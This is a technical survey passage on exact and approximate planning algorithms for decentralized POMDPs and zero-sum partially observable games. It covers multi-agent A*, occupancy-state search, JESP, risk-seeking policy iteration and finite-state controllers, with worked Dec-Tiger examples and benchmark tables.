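The search returns an optimal joint policy as long as H never underestimates the value of the best continuation. Suppose it returns π. Because π covers the whole horizon, its score contains no estimate and equals its value. Any other joint policy π′ begins with some partial policy that is still on the list. That partial policy scores at least the value of π′, because H is not an underestimate, and no higher than π, because the search takes the highest score first. So the value of π′ cannot exceed that of π. If H could be too low, the search might stop while the beginning of a better policy was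 still further down the list.

To get an estimate that is never too low, Szer and colleagues suppose that someone tells the agents the state as soon as φ ends:

H(φ) = Σₛ Pr(s | φ) · V(s)

V(s) is the most a team could earn in the remaining steps from a known state s, or any larger number. If the state is s, no continuation can earn more than V(s) on average, whatever the agents have observed. The average earnings of any continuation over all observation histories are therefore at most H(φ). The estimate also takes little computation, since the planner needs only one number per state for each number of remaining steps. In Dec-Tiger, that is two numbers for each number of remaining steps.

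### What a tighter estimate saves

The more the agents supposedly learn, the further the estimate rises above the truth. In three-step Dec-Tiger, the optimal policy starts with both agents listening twice. The score of that partial policy depends on what the agents are supposed to learn before the last step:

| What the agents learn | Score |
|---|---|
| The state (QMDP) | 16.0 |
| Everything either agent has heard (QPOMDP) | 13.0 |
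| Everything except the partner's latest sound | 8.8 |
| Nothing beyond their own sounds | 5.19, the true value |

Oliehoek and colleagues call the estimate in the third row QBG. It assumes the agents share their observations with a one-step delay, so each must act on its own latest observation before its partner's arrives.

The search must extend every partial policy that scores above the optimum before it can stop. With QMDP, these include the partial policies in which both agents open the same door at the first step, and 16 of the 81 ways to continue after both have listened once. The search computes 105,228 scores in total. With QPOMDP, only listening twice still scores high enough to be extended, and the search computes 6,651 scores. The problem has nearly 4.8 million complete joint policies.

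Tighter estimates take longer to compute. QPOMDP may require storing a number of values that grows exponentially with the horizon. QBG also requires a search over rules that map each agent's latest observation to an action. For two Mars rovers, each with six actions and eight observations, there are 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, pairs of rules for each joint history and joint action.

Szer and colleagues also tried running multi-agent A* on the remaining steps from each possible state. The agents learn the state once and are not told it again. With two steps left in Dec-Tiger, this heuristic gives a value of 18, compared with 40 for QMDP, because the agents open the treasure door and then know nothing about where the tiger is. In the experiments, the extra pruning sometimes made up for the extra computation.

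Even with a good estimate, the number of ways to extend a policy to the last step remains a problem. In four-step Dec-Tiger, a partial policy that covers three steps has 3⁸ × 3⁸, or about 43 million, extensions. Seuken and Zilberstein concluded in 2008 that multi-agent A* could solve problems at most one step longer than brute force could. Later versions avoid generating most of those extensions.

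### Merging histories without loss

Emery-Montemerlo's thesis had already reduced the number of rules by grouping similar histories, but it judged similarity by estimated payoffs, so the grouping could make the final plan worse by an unknown amount. Oliehoek and colleagues merge two histories θ₁ and θ₁′ of one agent only if they lead to the same beliefs about the state and the partner's history:

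Pr(s, θ₂ | θ₁) = Pr(s, θ₂ | θ₁′) for every state s and every partner history θ₂

In Dec-Tiger, "left, right" and "right, left" pass this test as long as both agents have only listened. The partner's future actions depend on θ₂, so the agent faces the same problem after either history, whatever plan the partner follows. The same continuation is therefore best after both histories, and the planner can require it without losing value.

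Two equivalent histories also remain equivalent if the agent takes the same action and receives the same observation after each. The planner can therefore merge histories at every step and build the next step's histories from the merged ones, without listing the full set. For the partial policy in which both agents listen three times, merging reduces the number of extensions from 43 million to 6,561.

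How much the planner can merge depends on the problem and on the partial policy. If both agents will open a door at the second step whatever they have heard, the next sound carries no information, so the planner can merge histories that differ only in that sound. Histories that differ in the first sound stay separate, because the agent can still use that sound to infer something about what its partner heard. When few histories can be merged, the method needs another way to reduce computation.

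Oliehoek and colleagues' solver, GMAA*-ICE, therefore also generates extensions one at a time, starting with the best. To find the best extension without listing them all, it runs a second A* search inside the first, over partly filled-in rules for the current step. Because it generates extensions in order of score, no remaining extension can score higher than the last one generated, so the solver can put off generating the rest until every other partial policy on the list scores lower than that. With a suitable estimate, the search still finds an optimal policy.

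### Choosing one action at a time

The nested search is needed because each extension fixes the actions for all histories of all agents at once. *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) introduces RS-MAA\*, a solver that orders all histories by length, then by agent, and extends a partial policy by choosing one action for the next history. Each partial policy then has at most |A| extensions, where |A| is the number of actions per agent.

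The search tree becomes much deeper in return. In four-step Dec-Tiger, each agent has 15 histories, so the tree is 30 levels deep instead of four. Merging equivalent histories reduces the depth again, because the solver makes only one choice for each group.

The number of complete joint policies does not change, but the solver can now reject a bad rule before it is finished. Suppose both agents have listened once in the three-step problem, and for the second step the solver first chooses that agent 1 opens the left door if it heard the tiger on the left. Even if the agents could pool everything they heard from then on, the best total would be about −15. This one score therefore eliminates 27 of the 81 pairs of rules for that step. In an example from Koops and colleagues, the small-step search creates 18 partial policies, whereas the original multi-agent A* would create 81.

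RS-MAA* extends the recursive idea of Szer and colleagues. It computes its estimates as if the agents shared their observations once, after the first d steps, and then finished the game without communicating. For each possible joint history up to that point, the planner computes the belief about the state and solves a smaller Dec-POMDP for the remaining steps. A smaller d gives the agents less information, so the estimate is tighter, but the remaining problem is longer and harder to solve. Setting d to 3 is usually a good compromise.

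Two additions keep this affordable:

- **Stopping early.** At any moment during an A* search, the highest score on the list is an upper bound on the optimum. The solver can therefore break off the smaller search after 200 extensions, or sooner if the score has already dropped far below that of the parent, and use the highest remaining score as its estimate.
- **Reusing results.** The same smaller problem often arises from several partial policies, so the solver stores each answer.

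This kind of estimate works especially well in Dec-Tiger. Sharing the first few sounds helps the agents only until one of them opens a door and the tiger moves, so the estimate stays close to the truth over the later steps. QBG lets the agents keep sharing at every step, so its error builds up.

Al-Husseini and colleagues, who extended RS-MAA* to agents that can communicate some of the time, call it the state-of-the-art exact algorithm for Dec-POMDPs.

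### The occupancy state

Multi-agent A* searches the continuations of each partial policy separately, even when two partial policies leave the team in equivalent situations. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) avoids this duplication by describing the team's situation independently of how the team reached it.

Imagine a planner who gives the agents their rules one step at a time but never learns what they observe. It knows the starting distribution and every rule so far, which is enough to calculate the probability of each combination of a hidden state s and a joint history θ (everything all the agents have done and observed). This distribution is the occupancy state, ξ. After both agents in Dec-Tiger have listened once, it is:

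| | Both heard left | Agent 1 left, agent 2 right | Agent 1 right, agent 2 left | Both heard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.36125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.01125 |
| Tiger right | 0.01125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.36125 |

The planner's next move is a joint decision rule d, which gives every agent an action for each of its own histories. If a = d(θ) is the joint action that the rule assigns to θ, the occupancy state changes as follows:

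ξ′(s′, θao) = Σₛ ξ(s, θ) · P(s′, o | s, a)

Here θao is the history θ followed by joint action a and joint observation o. Histories in which the agents act differently from d get probability zero. The expected reward for the step is

R(ξ, d) = Σ ξ(s, θ) · R(s, d(θ))

where the sum runs over all states and joint histories. For the rule "open the door opposite the sound", the table gives 2 × 0.36125 × 20 − 2 × 0.01125 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2.

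Nothing in this process is random from the planner's point of view. The current occupancy state and the rule determine the next one exactly, so the planner faces an MDP whose state it always knows. Bellman's recursion, the standard way to solve an MDP, then applies:

Vₜ(ξ) = max over d of [ R(ξ, d) + Vₜ₊₁(ξ′) ]

Vₜ(ξ) is the most the team can earn from step t on, and the value after the last step is zero. Dibangoye and colleagues prove by induction from the last step that solving this MDP gives an optimal joint policy for the Dec-POMDP. The planner may choose only rules that base each agent's action on that agent's own history, so each agent still acts only on what it has seen and done.

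Merging equivalent histories makes occupancy states coincide more often. If either agent opens a door at the first step of Dec-Tiger, the sounds that follow carry no information, so all the histories merge and the tiger is again equally likely to be behind either door. Eight of the nine possible joint actions lead to this same occupancy state, so the planner can solve the rest of the problem once for all eight.

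An occupancy state is much larger than a POMDP belief, which always has one number per state. After nine rounds of listening in Dec-Tiger, the occupancy state has 2 × 512 × 512 = 524,288 entries before merging. The agents also cannot use it in place of their own histories during play, because it does not depend on what they hear.

If the agents satisfy the independence conditions under which only the latest observation matters, the planner can leave out the histories. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) solves such problems using only a distribution over states.

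### Closing the gap between two bounds

Occupancy states form a continuous set, so a solver cannot compute the value of each one. Dibangoye and colleagues show how to infer the values of some from those of others. Under a fixed plan for the remaining steps, the team's expected reward is a linear function of the occupancy state. The optimal value is the maximum of finitely many such functions, one for each plan, so it is convex (it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points).

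Take Dec-Tiger with one step left and no private information, where the occupancy state is just the probability p that the tiger is on the left. Listening earns −2, opening the right door together earns 70p − 50, and opening the left door together earns 20 − 70p. The optimal value is the largest of the three. Suppose a solver has worked out only the values at p = 0.5 and p = 1, which are −2 and 20. It can already bound the value at p = 0.8:

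- The best plan for p = 1, opening the right door, earns 6 at p = 0.8, so the optimal value there is at least 6.
- The straight line between the two known points has a height of 11.2 at p = 0.8, so the optimal value is at most 11.2.

Feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI), the solver of Dibangoye and colleagues, maintains bounds of both kinds for every step. It starts with crude ones. In three-step Dec-Tiger, the lower bound is three times the worst possible reward, or −303, and the upper bound is the MDP value of 60. It then repeats these operations:

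1. Start from the initial occupancy state. At each step, choose the decision rule that looks best according to the upper bound, and move to the occupancy state it leads to.
2. Stop at the horizon, or earlier if the two bounds are equal.
3. Go back through the occupancy states just visited, from last to first, and update both bounds at each.

The search can stop when the upper and lower bounds at the starting point are within ε of each other, since the plan that gives the lower bound is then ε-optimal. If the search stops earlier, that plan's value is still within the remaining gap of the optimum.

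To keep the occupancy states small, FB-HSVI merges histories that end in the same m actions and observations. It uses the smallest m for which all the merged histories are equivalent in the sense of Oliehoek and colleagues, and recalculates m for each occupancy state. Comparing the ends of two histories is much faster than comparing two large distributions, but it leaves some equivalent histories unmerged. In Dec-Tiger, the observation histories "left, right" and "right, left" are equivalent but end differently. After three rounds of listening, FB-HSVI therefore keeps all eight histories, while comparing the distributions would merge them into four groups.

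FB-HSVI lengthens its window of recent history until merging histories loses nothing. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) warns that such a window gives suboptimal plans if something important happened before it, but that applies to windows of fixed length. The paper also notes that the method still takes exponential time, which is a stronger objection. Choosing a rule at a single occupancy state can mean searching an enormous set, and few histories can be merged when a problem has little structure.

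### Giving up optimality for longer horizons

"Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\*" (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) restricts the small-step search in three ways to get an approximate method, policy-finding A\*.

First, each agent's action may depend only on its last k observations. At step 50 of Dec-Tiger, an agent that remembers everything has 2⁴⁹ possible histories, while one that remembers only the last three sounds has eight. The restriction can lower the value of the best available plan. An agent that has heard left, left, right, left, left has good evidence that the tiger is on the left, but with k = 3 it can use only right, left, left.

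The solver then merges windows that lead to the same beliefs, provided the beliefs still match as the agent forgets the older observations in the window one by one. Without this condition, two merged windows might have to be separated later, as old observations drop out. Koops and colleagues prove that these mergers cause no loss beyond that already caused by using a window.

The second restriction is a cap on the number of partial policies that the solver extends. Ordinary A* search tends to keep returning to short partial policies, because more of their score comes from an optimistic estimate. Policy-finding A* allows an average of L extensions per step of the horizon and drops partial policies that fall behind this schedule. With a horizon of 50 and L = 100, it extends at most 5,000 partial policies, and after the first 1,000 it discards any that do not yet reach about the tenth step.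 The schedule always leaves at least one partial policy to extend, so the search ends with a complete plan.

An earlier approximate method kept only the k best extensions of each partial policy, with the same k everywhere. If the steps share one limit instead, the solver can spend more effort on those where several choices have similar scores.

The third change is to use looser estimates. An exact search needs a tight estimate to rule out every alternative, but a capped search only needs one that ranks good partial policies above bad ones, so it doesn't matter if all the scores are too high by a similar amount. Policy-finding A* treats the next few steps as a small Dec-POMDP and uses the MDP value for the rest, or even the largest possible reward at every step. This steers the search towards plans that earn rewards soon, and Koops and colleagues found that it has trouble when the best long-term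 plan requires giving up reward early on.

### Upper bounds from revealing the state now and then

A plan found this way comes with no indication of how good it is, so the same paper also describes terminal-reward A*, an algorithm that computes an upper bound on what any joint policy can earn. The exact solvers' best estimates could provide this bound, but they take too much time or memory to compute at long horizons. QMDP is practical at those horizons, but it assumes the state is revealed at every step, so its bound is very loose.

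Terminal-reward A* reveals the state only every r steps. Between revelations, the agents face a Dec-POMDP with horizon r, and the solver can reuse its solution for each starting state. The total value is a valid upper bound because extra information never lowers the best achievable value.

In Dec-Tiger with r = 5, agents who have just learned where the tiger is can open the treasure door together for 20 points. They then face an ordinary four-step problem, worth 4.80. The long-run average is therefore at most about 5 points per step, compared with a QMDP bound of 20.

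Koops and colleagues tighten the bound further by delaying the news for one step. At step r the agents pool their observations, which gives them a common belief b, but they have to choose a joint action a before they learn the state:

maxₐ Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is an upper bound on the team's reward over the remaining steps if the agents start by taking action a in state s. The maximum is taken outside the sum, so the same action must be used for every state possible under b. In three-step Dec-Tiger with r = 2, the bound is 16 if the state is revealed before the last step and 13 if it is revealed later.

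A larger r usually gives a tighter bound but makes the small Dec-POMDPs harder to solve. Koops and colleagues used values of 3 and 5. When RS-MAA* can compute a bound, its bound is generally tighter than the one from terminal-reward A*, so revealing the state is mainly useful at horizons that the exact solver cannot handle.

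## Approximation by limiting memory and improving one agent at a time

Even with a cap on the number of partial policies, heuristic search chooses rules for all the agents together. It is much cheaper to improve one agent's policy at a time. The forward planners of Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues used this shortcut to choose the rules for a single step, and Nair and colleagues had already applied it to complete policies in the paper that introduced Dec-Tiger. Their method, joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP), works as follows:

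1. Give every agent a policy, for example a random one.
2. Pick one agent, hold the others' policies fixed, and compute its best response.
3. If the best response raises the team's value, adopt it. Otherwise keep the old policy.
4. Move to the next agent, and stop once no agent can raise the value by changing its policy alone.

The value can never fall, because an agent's current policy is always one of the candidates for its best response. Each adopted change raises the value, so the search never returns to a joint policy it has left. Since the number of joint policies is finite, the search must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. This argument relies on the shared reward. Between opponents, one player's improvement is the other's loss, and the same procedure can cycle forever.

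JESP has no better worst-case running time than exhaustive search, since it might pass through every joint policy. In practice, each round compares far fewer policies. In three-step Dec-Tiger, finding a best response means comparing 2,187 policies for one agent, while exhaustive search compares 4.8 million pairs of policies.

Nair and colleagues also found a faster way to compute the best response, using dynamic programming over beliefs about the tiger's position and the partner's history. On a 2 GHz computer, listing the policies took more than five minutes at horizon 3, while dynamic programming finished too quickly to measure. Dynamic programming reached horizon 7 in 30 seconds, but going from horizon 6 to 7 multiplied the running time by 22, so this method also becomes impractical at slightly longer horizons.

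### Equilibria that no agent can leave alone

JESP can stop at a poor equilibrium. Nair and colleagues tried a variant of Dec-Tiger in which the agents earn 0 instead of −50 if they both open the right-hand door when the tiger is behind it. The best two-step plan is to open that door together twice, which earns an average total of 20. From some random starting policies, JESP settled on both agents listening twice, which earns −4. Neither agent has a reason to change, because it would lose heavily on average by opening a door while its partner listens. JESP found the better plan when restarted from other random policies.

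*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, by Amit Sinha, Matthieu Geist and Aditya Mahajan, shows the problem in a one-step game. Two agents each choose action a or b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if their choices differ.

Suppose each agent starts out choosing a with probability 0.9. The first agent to update compares:

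- choosing a: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8
- choosing b: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.4

It therefore switches to always choosing a, its partner does the same, and the team is stuck at 2. If the starting probability is 0.1 instead, both agents end up choosing b and earn 6.

If the partner chooses a with probability q, a is worth 12q − 10 and b is worth 6 − 16q, so the first agent picks a whenever q is above 4/7. If q were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the search would end at the worse outcome about 43% of the time.

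### Overvaluing the best case

Sinha and his co-authors get past this by changing what the agents maximise during the early rounds. In place of the average payoff E[X], they use the entropic risk measure:

(1/λ) · log E[e^(λX)]

The exponential gives high payoffs extra weight, and the logarithm and the division by λ turn the result back into points. As λ approaches 0, the measure approaches the ordinary average. As λ grows, it approaches the best payoff that has any chance of occurring, so an agent that maximises it is risk-seeking. When the partner chooses a with probability 0.9, the two actions are worth:

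| λ | Choosing a | Choosing b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.80 | −8.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| 0.55 | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 3.70 |

The exact threshold comes from asking when b is worth more:

0.1e^(6λ) + 0.9e^(−10λ) > 0.9e^(2λ) + 0.1e^(−10λ)

Multiplying by 10, collecting terms and dividing by e^(2λ) gives

e^(4λ) + 8e^(−12λ) > 9

Near the threshold the second term is only about 0.01, so the condition is almost exactly e^(4λ) > 9, and λ must exceed about 0.549. The 4 is the difference between the payoffs of 6 and 2, the 9 is the odds that the partner chooses a, and the penalty of −10 has almost no influence.

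When λ is above the threshold, the first agent switches to b. Its partner's best response is then b for any λ, because b guarantees 6 and the other action guarantees −10. Both agents keep playing b when they return to the ordinary average, so the team earns 6.

Ignoring penalties can also leave a team stuck in a bad equilibrium. One example is one-step Dec-Tiger with λ = 1 and both agents listening at first. Opening a door alone gives a reward of 9 or −101 with equal probability. The risk-seeking measure values this at about 8.3, compared with −2 for listening, so the first agent opens a door and its partner then opens the same one. This is the equilibrium worth −15 on average, and the agents stay there even when λ is lowered to 0, although listening would have given them −2.

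### Policies with a fixed number of memory states

The faster version of JESP still slows down as the horizon grows, because the partner's history gets longer at every step. A finite-state controller avoids this by having a fixed number of nodes and limiting the agent's memory to the current one. Each node has an action and a rule that gives the next node for each observation.

The optimal three-step plan for Dec-Tiger, repeated forever, fits in a controller with six nodes:

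| Node | Action | Next node after hearing left | Next node after hearing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Listen | One left | One right |
| One left | Listen | Two left | Mixed |
| One right | Listen | Mixed | Two right |
| Two left | Open right | Start | Start |
| Two right | Open left | Start | Start |
| Mixed | Listen | Start | Start |

The first two steps of each cycle earn −2 each, and the third earns 9.19 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, repeating the cycle forever is worth (−2 − 1.8 + 0.81 × 9.19) / (1 − 0.729), or about 13.45. FB-HSVI, the occupancy-state solver, obtains the same value for this problem.

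*Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) combines controllers with alternating best responses in a solver called Inf-JESP. To compute its best response, an agent needs a belief over only the hidden state, its partner's current node and its own latest observation. Against the six-node controller above, that belief covers 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 combinations at every step. With full histories, the partner alone would have 524,288 possible histories by the twentieth step.

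An ordinary POMDP solver then finds the best response, and Inf-JESP turns the solution into a new controller. With an exact POMDP solver and a limit on the number of nodes, the search would reach an equilibrium among controllers within that limit after finitely many rounds. Enough random restarts would find the best such controllers. In practice, Inf-JESP stops its POMDP solver after five seconds, so it may stop slightly short of an equilibrium.

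Restarts matter most in Dec-Tiger. A single random start gave an average value of −35.47 over 500 runs, worse than the −20 that two agents would get by listening forever. The best of 100 starts reached 13.44 but took nearly three and a half hours on a laptop. In the problem of meeting on a 3 × 3 grid, a single start averaged 5.79, against 5.81 for the best of 100.

You et al. also tried planning the initial controllers. They solved the problem as if the agents shared all their observations, then gave each agent a controller that assumes its partner observed whatever was most likely. Starting from these controllers, Inf-JESP reached a value of 13.44 in Dec-Tiger in 201 seconds.

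The same start did worse than random starts on recycling robots, a problem in which two robots decide independently whether to collect small cans, collect large ones or recharge. It led to a value of 25.65, compared with an average of 30.60 from random starts and a best known value of 31.93. Starting from a plan that relies on shared information can evidently lead to poor results when the agents can't share it.

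### RS-CPI

Inf-JESP does not limit the size of its controllers in practice, and for box pushing it returned controllers with several hundred nodes. Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration (RS-CPI; Sinha et al., 2026) fixes the number of memory states in advance, at two per agent in its main experiments. At each step, an agent's rule uses the agent's latest observation and memory state to select an action and the next memory state. The rule can be partly random and can differ from step to step, so the agent doesn't have to use memory to keep track of time.

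One round of the algorithm updates every agent's rule at every step, starting with the last step:

1. Compute how likely each combination of hidden state, observations and memory states is at each step under the current policies.
2. Compute the value of each joint choice of actions a and next memory states z in each hidden state s:

   Q(s, a, z) = R(s, a) + (1/λ) · log E[e^(λQ′)]

Here Q′ is the value of whatever the agents find and choose at the next step, and the average is over the next state, the observations and the agents' random choices.
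3. For one agent, average these values over everything it cannot see, again with the risk-seeking measure, and find its best choice for each observation and memory state.
4. Have the agent follow the new choice with probability α and its old rule with probability 1 − α.

Over successive rounds, λ falls steadily to 0. The algorithm then continues with the ordinary average until the policies stop improving, so the risk-seeking rounds are only used to find a better starting point.

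The mixing in the fourth operation, which is why the algorithm is called "conservative", keeps some probability on old choices. The agent therefore continues to visit memory states it might otherwise stop using, and the algorithm can learn what to do there. Without mixing, every rule becomes deterministic after the first round, and some memory states are never used. The rule for an unused memory state has no effect on the reward, so the algorithm has no basis for improving it, and the agent has no reason to start using that state until its rule is good.

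### What the guarantees cover

For a fixed λ, no update lowers the team's risk-seeking value, so the values converge. At the limit, each agent's rule at each step is the best available when every other rule is held fixed, including the agent's own rules at other steps. This condition is therefore weaker than an equilibrium.

For example, to use two sounds at the third step of Dec-Tiger, an agent has to store the first sound and later act on what it stored. If it currently does neither, changing only one of these rules doesn't help, because a stored sound has no effect unless the third-step rule uses it, and that rule can't benefit from a memory that holds nothing useful. Changing both rules might help, and JESP would find the improvement because it replaces the agent's whole policy.

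The work in each round grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and memory states, and linearly with the horizon. For two Mars rovers with two memory states each, the algorithm tracks 256 × 8² × 2² = 65,536 combinations of state, observations and memory states at every step, regardless of the horizon. A rover that remembered everything would have about 134 million possible histories by the tenth step.

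This does not conflict with the NEXP result, since RS-CPI finds only a local optimum among policies with limited memory. The guarantee doesn't bound the number of rounds convergence takes, and it ensures that the process ends after finitely many rounds only when α = 1, which means no mixing. The work per round still grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the algorithm tracks their observations and memory states jointly.

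### Removing parts of the algorithm

With two memory states per agent, RS-CPI scores close to FB-HSVI and policy-finding A* on most of the problems in its tests, although it falls well behind on Dec-Tiger at long horizons. To find out which parts of the algorithm matter, Sinha and his co-authors ran it with mixing alone, with risk-seeking alone and with neither. The last column of this table gives the better result of the two versions without mixing:

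| Problem | Horizon | Full RS-CPI | Mixing only | Best without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 13.76 | 8.42 | −20.00 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 120.30 | 91.93 | −200.00 |
| Recycling robots | 1,000 | 3,077.63 | 3,074.56 | 3,071.01 |
| Box pushing | 10 | 223.78 | 55.95 | 103.25 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 2,352.18 | 771.35 | 753.44 |
| Mars rovers | 10 | 26.32 | 18.02 | 24.68 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 252.63 | 178.60 | 249.29 |

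In Dec-Tiger, both versions without mixing earn exactly −2 per step, the same as agents that always listen. Box pushing needs both parts. Two agents earn its large reward by pushing a big box at the same moment, while either can earn a minor reward by pushing a small box alone, so it resembles the game with payoffs of 2 and 6. Neither part makes much difference for recycling robots.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit somewhat. α and the starting λ were tuned separately for each problem, and the reduced versions ran with the same settings as the full algorithm, so mixing alone might do better with an α chosen for it. All the scores are also the best of five random starts, so RS-CPI reduces the dependence on a lucky start but does not remove it.

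### Problems where only the start is uncertain

RS-CPI keeps the partner's memory small, but computing each best response still means handling noisy observations and unpredictable transitions. Some robot tasks have neither at the level where planning happens. For example, a robot that reaches a door finds out for certain whether it is locked.

*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz et al., 2026) defines deterministic Dec-POMDPs, in which the state and the joint action fully determine the next state and what each agent observes. Only the starting state is uncertain. Dec-Tiger is not in this class, because listening sometimes gives the wrong answer and the tiger moves at random.

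Their solver, iterative deterministic POMDP planning (IDPP), alternates best responses as Inf-JESP does. If the partner follows a deterministic controller, the controller's current node determines the partner's action. The state and the two actions determine the next state and both observations, and the partner's observation then determines the controller's next node. The agent's best-response problem is therefore also deterministic.

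In a problem like this, the number of states an agent considers possible never increases, because each state leads to exactly one next state and observations can only rule states out. A specialised POMDP solver takes advantage of this. The largest test problem has more than 10 million states but only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible starting states, so a belief never covers more than 16,384 states.

IDPP starts by having each agent plan as if its partners could see the state and followed a fixed policy based on it. This avoids listing joint observations, which would number more than 3 million for two agents with 1,800 observations each.

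### The new test problems

You and colleagues built two families of problems whose size they can adjust:

- **Canadian traveller.** Two agents cross a square road network to their own destinations, and some of the roads may be blocked. The agents know each road's length and its chance of being blocked, but find out whether it is open only when they reach one of its ends. The team earns 500 for each agent that arrives and pays for the distance travelled. Because the agents see each other's positions, one can infer from the other's detour that a road is closed.
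- **Collecting.** Two agents carry boxes to marked squares on a grid, for 100 points per box. They know where the obstacles and destinations are, but not where the boxes are or where they themselves start, and each sees only the nine squares around it.

The table gives average discounted scores over ten runs. MC-JESP, the solver from *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (2023), has no explicit model of the problem, so it computes best responses from a simulator. MAPPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method that learns policies by trial and error.

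| Problem | States | Observations per agent | Inf-JESP | MC-JESP | MAPPO | IDPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, 3 × 3, 5 uncertain roads | 2,600 | 279 | 918 | 874 | 809 | 913 |
| Traveller, 4 × 4, 8 uncertain roads | 65,500 | 656 | failed | 744 | 543 | 868 |
| Traveller, 4 × 4, 12 uncertain roads | 1.05 million | 928 | failed | 460 | 428 | 798 |
| Traveller, 5 × 5, 14 uncertain roads | over 10 million | 1,830 | failed | 531 | 253 | 873 |
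| Collecting, 4 × 3, 2 boxes | 4,700 | 166 | 186 | 178 | 125 | 184 |
| Collecting, 4 × 4, 3 boxes | 52,900 | 593 | failed | 253 | 189 | 268 |
| Collecting, 5 × 5, 4 boxes | 2.82 million | 1,750 | failed | 237 | 198 | 316 |

Inf-JESP did slightly better on the smallest problem of each family, but ran out of memory or time on all the others. IDPP was also faster than MC-JESP on every problem. It took 28 minutes on the largest traveller problem, where MC-JESP took 69, and 78 minutes on the largest collecting problem, where MC-JESP took 142. MC-JESP had a budget of one second per controller node and might improve with more time. MAPPO trained for 10,000 episodes instead of under a time limit, so its scores don't show what longer training would achieve.

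Most of IDPP's advantage on the largest traveller problem comes from the alternating best responses. Its starting policies alone score 517 there, and the later rounds raise that to 873.

You et al. give no upper bounds, but the rewards imply crude ones. Two travellers can earn at most 1,000, and four boxes can yield at most 400, before deductions for distance or delay. IDPP's score of 873 on the largest traveller problem is therefore at least 87% of the optimum, and its 316 on the largest collecting problem is at least 79%.

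Multi-agent A* ran out of memory on the smallest traveller problem, even with a horizon of 10. The experiments used the basic algorithm of Szer and colleagues and did not include FB-HSVI or policy-finding A*, which handle much longer horizons. The results therefore show that IDPP beats other best-response solvers on these problems, but not that it beats the strongest heuristic search.

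## Two players with opposed rewards

Optimal play in a zero-sum POSG often has to be random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, use a version of Matching Pennies as an example. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, player 2 picks without seeing the choice, and player 1 receives this amount from player 2:

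| | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks heads | +2 | −1 |
| Player 1 picks tails | −1 | +1 |

If player 1 always picks the same side, player 2 picks the other and wins every time. If player 1 picks heads with probability 2/5, it earns 0.2 on average whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 0.2 by also picking heads with probability 2/5, so the value of the game is 0.2.

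A policy's exploitability is the difference between the value of the game and what the policy earns against an opponent that plays a best response to it. The value here is 0.2. If player 1 tosses a fair coin, player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 0 by always picking tails, so the coin's exploitability is 0.2. If player 2 always picks heads, player 1 can earn 2, so player 2's exploitability is 1.8. For a pair of policies, Delage and colleagues average the two exploitabilities. Computing this average requires solving a POMDP to find a best response to each policy, but it doesn't require knowing the value of the game.

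### Solving the game as a tree

One way to solve a zero-sum POSG is to write it out as a tree of everything that could happen, but the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. In Adversarial Tiger, a two-state test game, one player has three actions, the other has two, and each receives one of two observations at every step. Each step therefore multiplies the number of joint histories by 24, and by the tenth step there are about 2.6 trillion.

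Once the game tree is built, solving it takes time polynomial in its size. In 1996, Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel showed how to do this with a single linear program, using the "sequence form". This form describes a policy by one number for each sequence of the player's own actions and observations. The number is the product of the probabilities of choosing those actions. In four-step Adversarial Tiger, player 1 needs 777 such numbers. Representing its policy as a random mixture of deterministic policies would take a probability for each of 14,348,907 policy trees.

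The expected payoff is a sum over the ends of the tree, and each term multiplies one number from each player. If one player's numbers are fixed, the payoff is linear in the other's, so finding the opponent's best reply is a linear program. Every minimising linear program has a matching maximising one with the same optimal value. Replacing the opponent's program with its match turns "maximise the worst case" into one maximisation over the player's own numbers and the matching program's variables.

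This substitution does not help a team, because both agents maximise the same product, which can have several separate peaks, like the payoffs of 2 and 6 in the game from the last section. The tree of the tiling game on an n × n grid has only about n⁴ pairs of positions, but finding the best joint policy solves the tiling puzzle, which is NP-complete even when the input is as long as the grid. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm finds a team's best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The linear program also requires each side to remember everything it has seen and done, so it cannot handle competing teams whose members have different information.

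Regret minimisation solves the same tree by repeated play. As Becker and Sunberg explain, an action's regret is how much more it would have earned in past rounds than the policies the player actually used. In each new round, the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets.

Suppose both players in Matching Pennies start by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. Player 1 earns 0.25 on average and would have earned 0.5 by always playing heads, so it plays heads with certainty in the next round. Player 2 would likewise have done better with tails, so it switches to tails, and player 1 loses a point. The players keep switching, but each player's average policy over all rounds converges to playing heads with probability 2/5.

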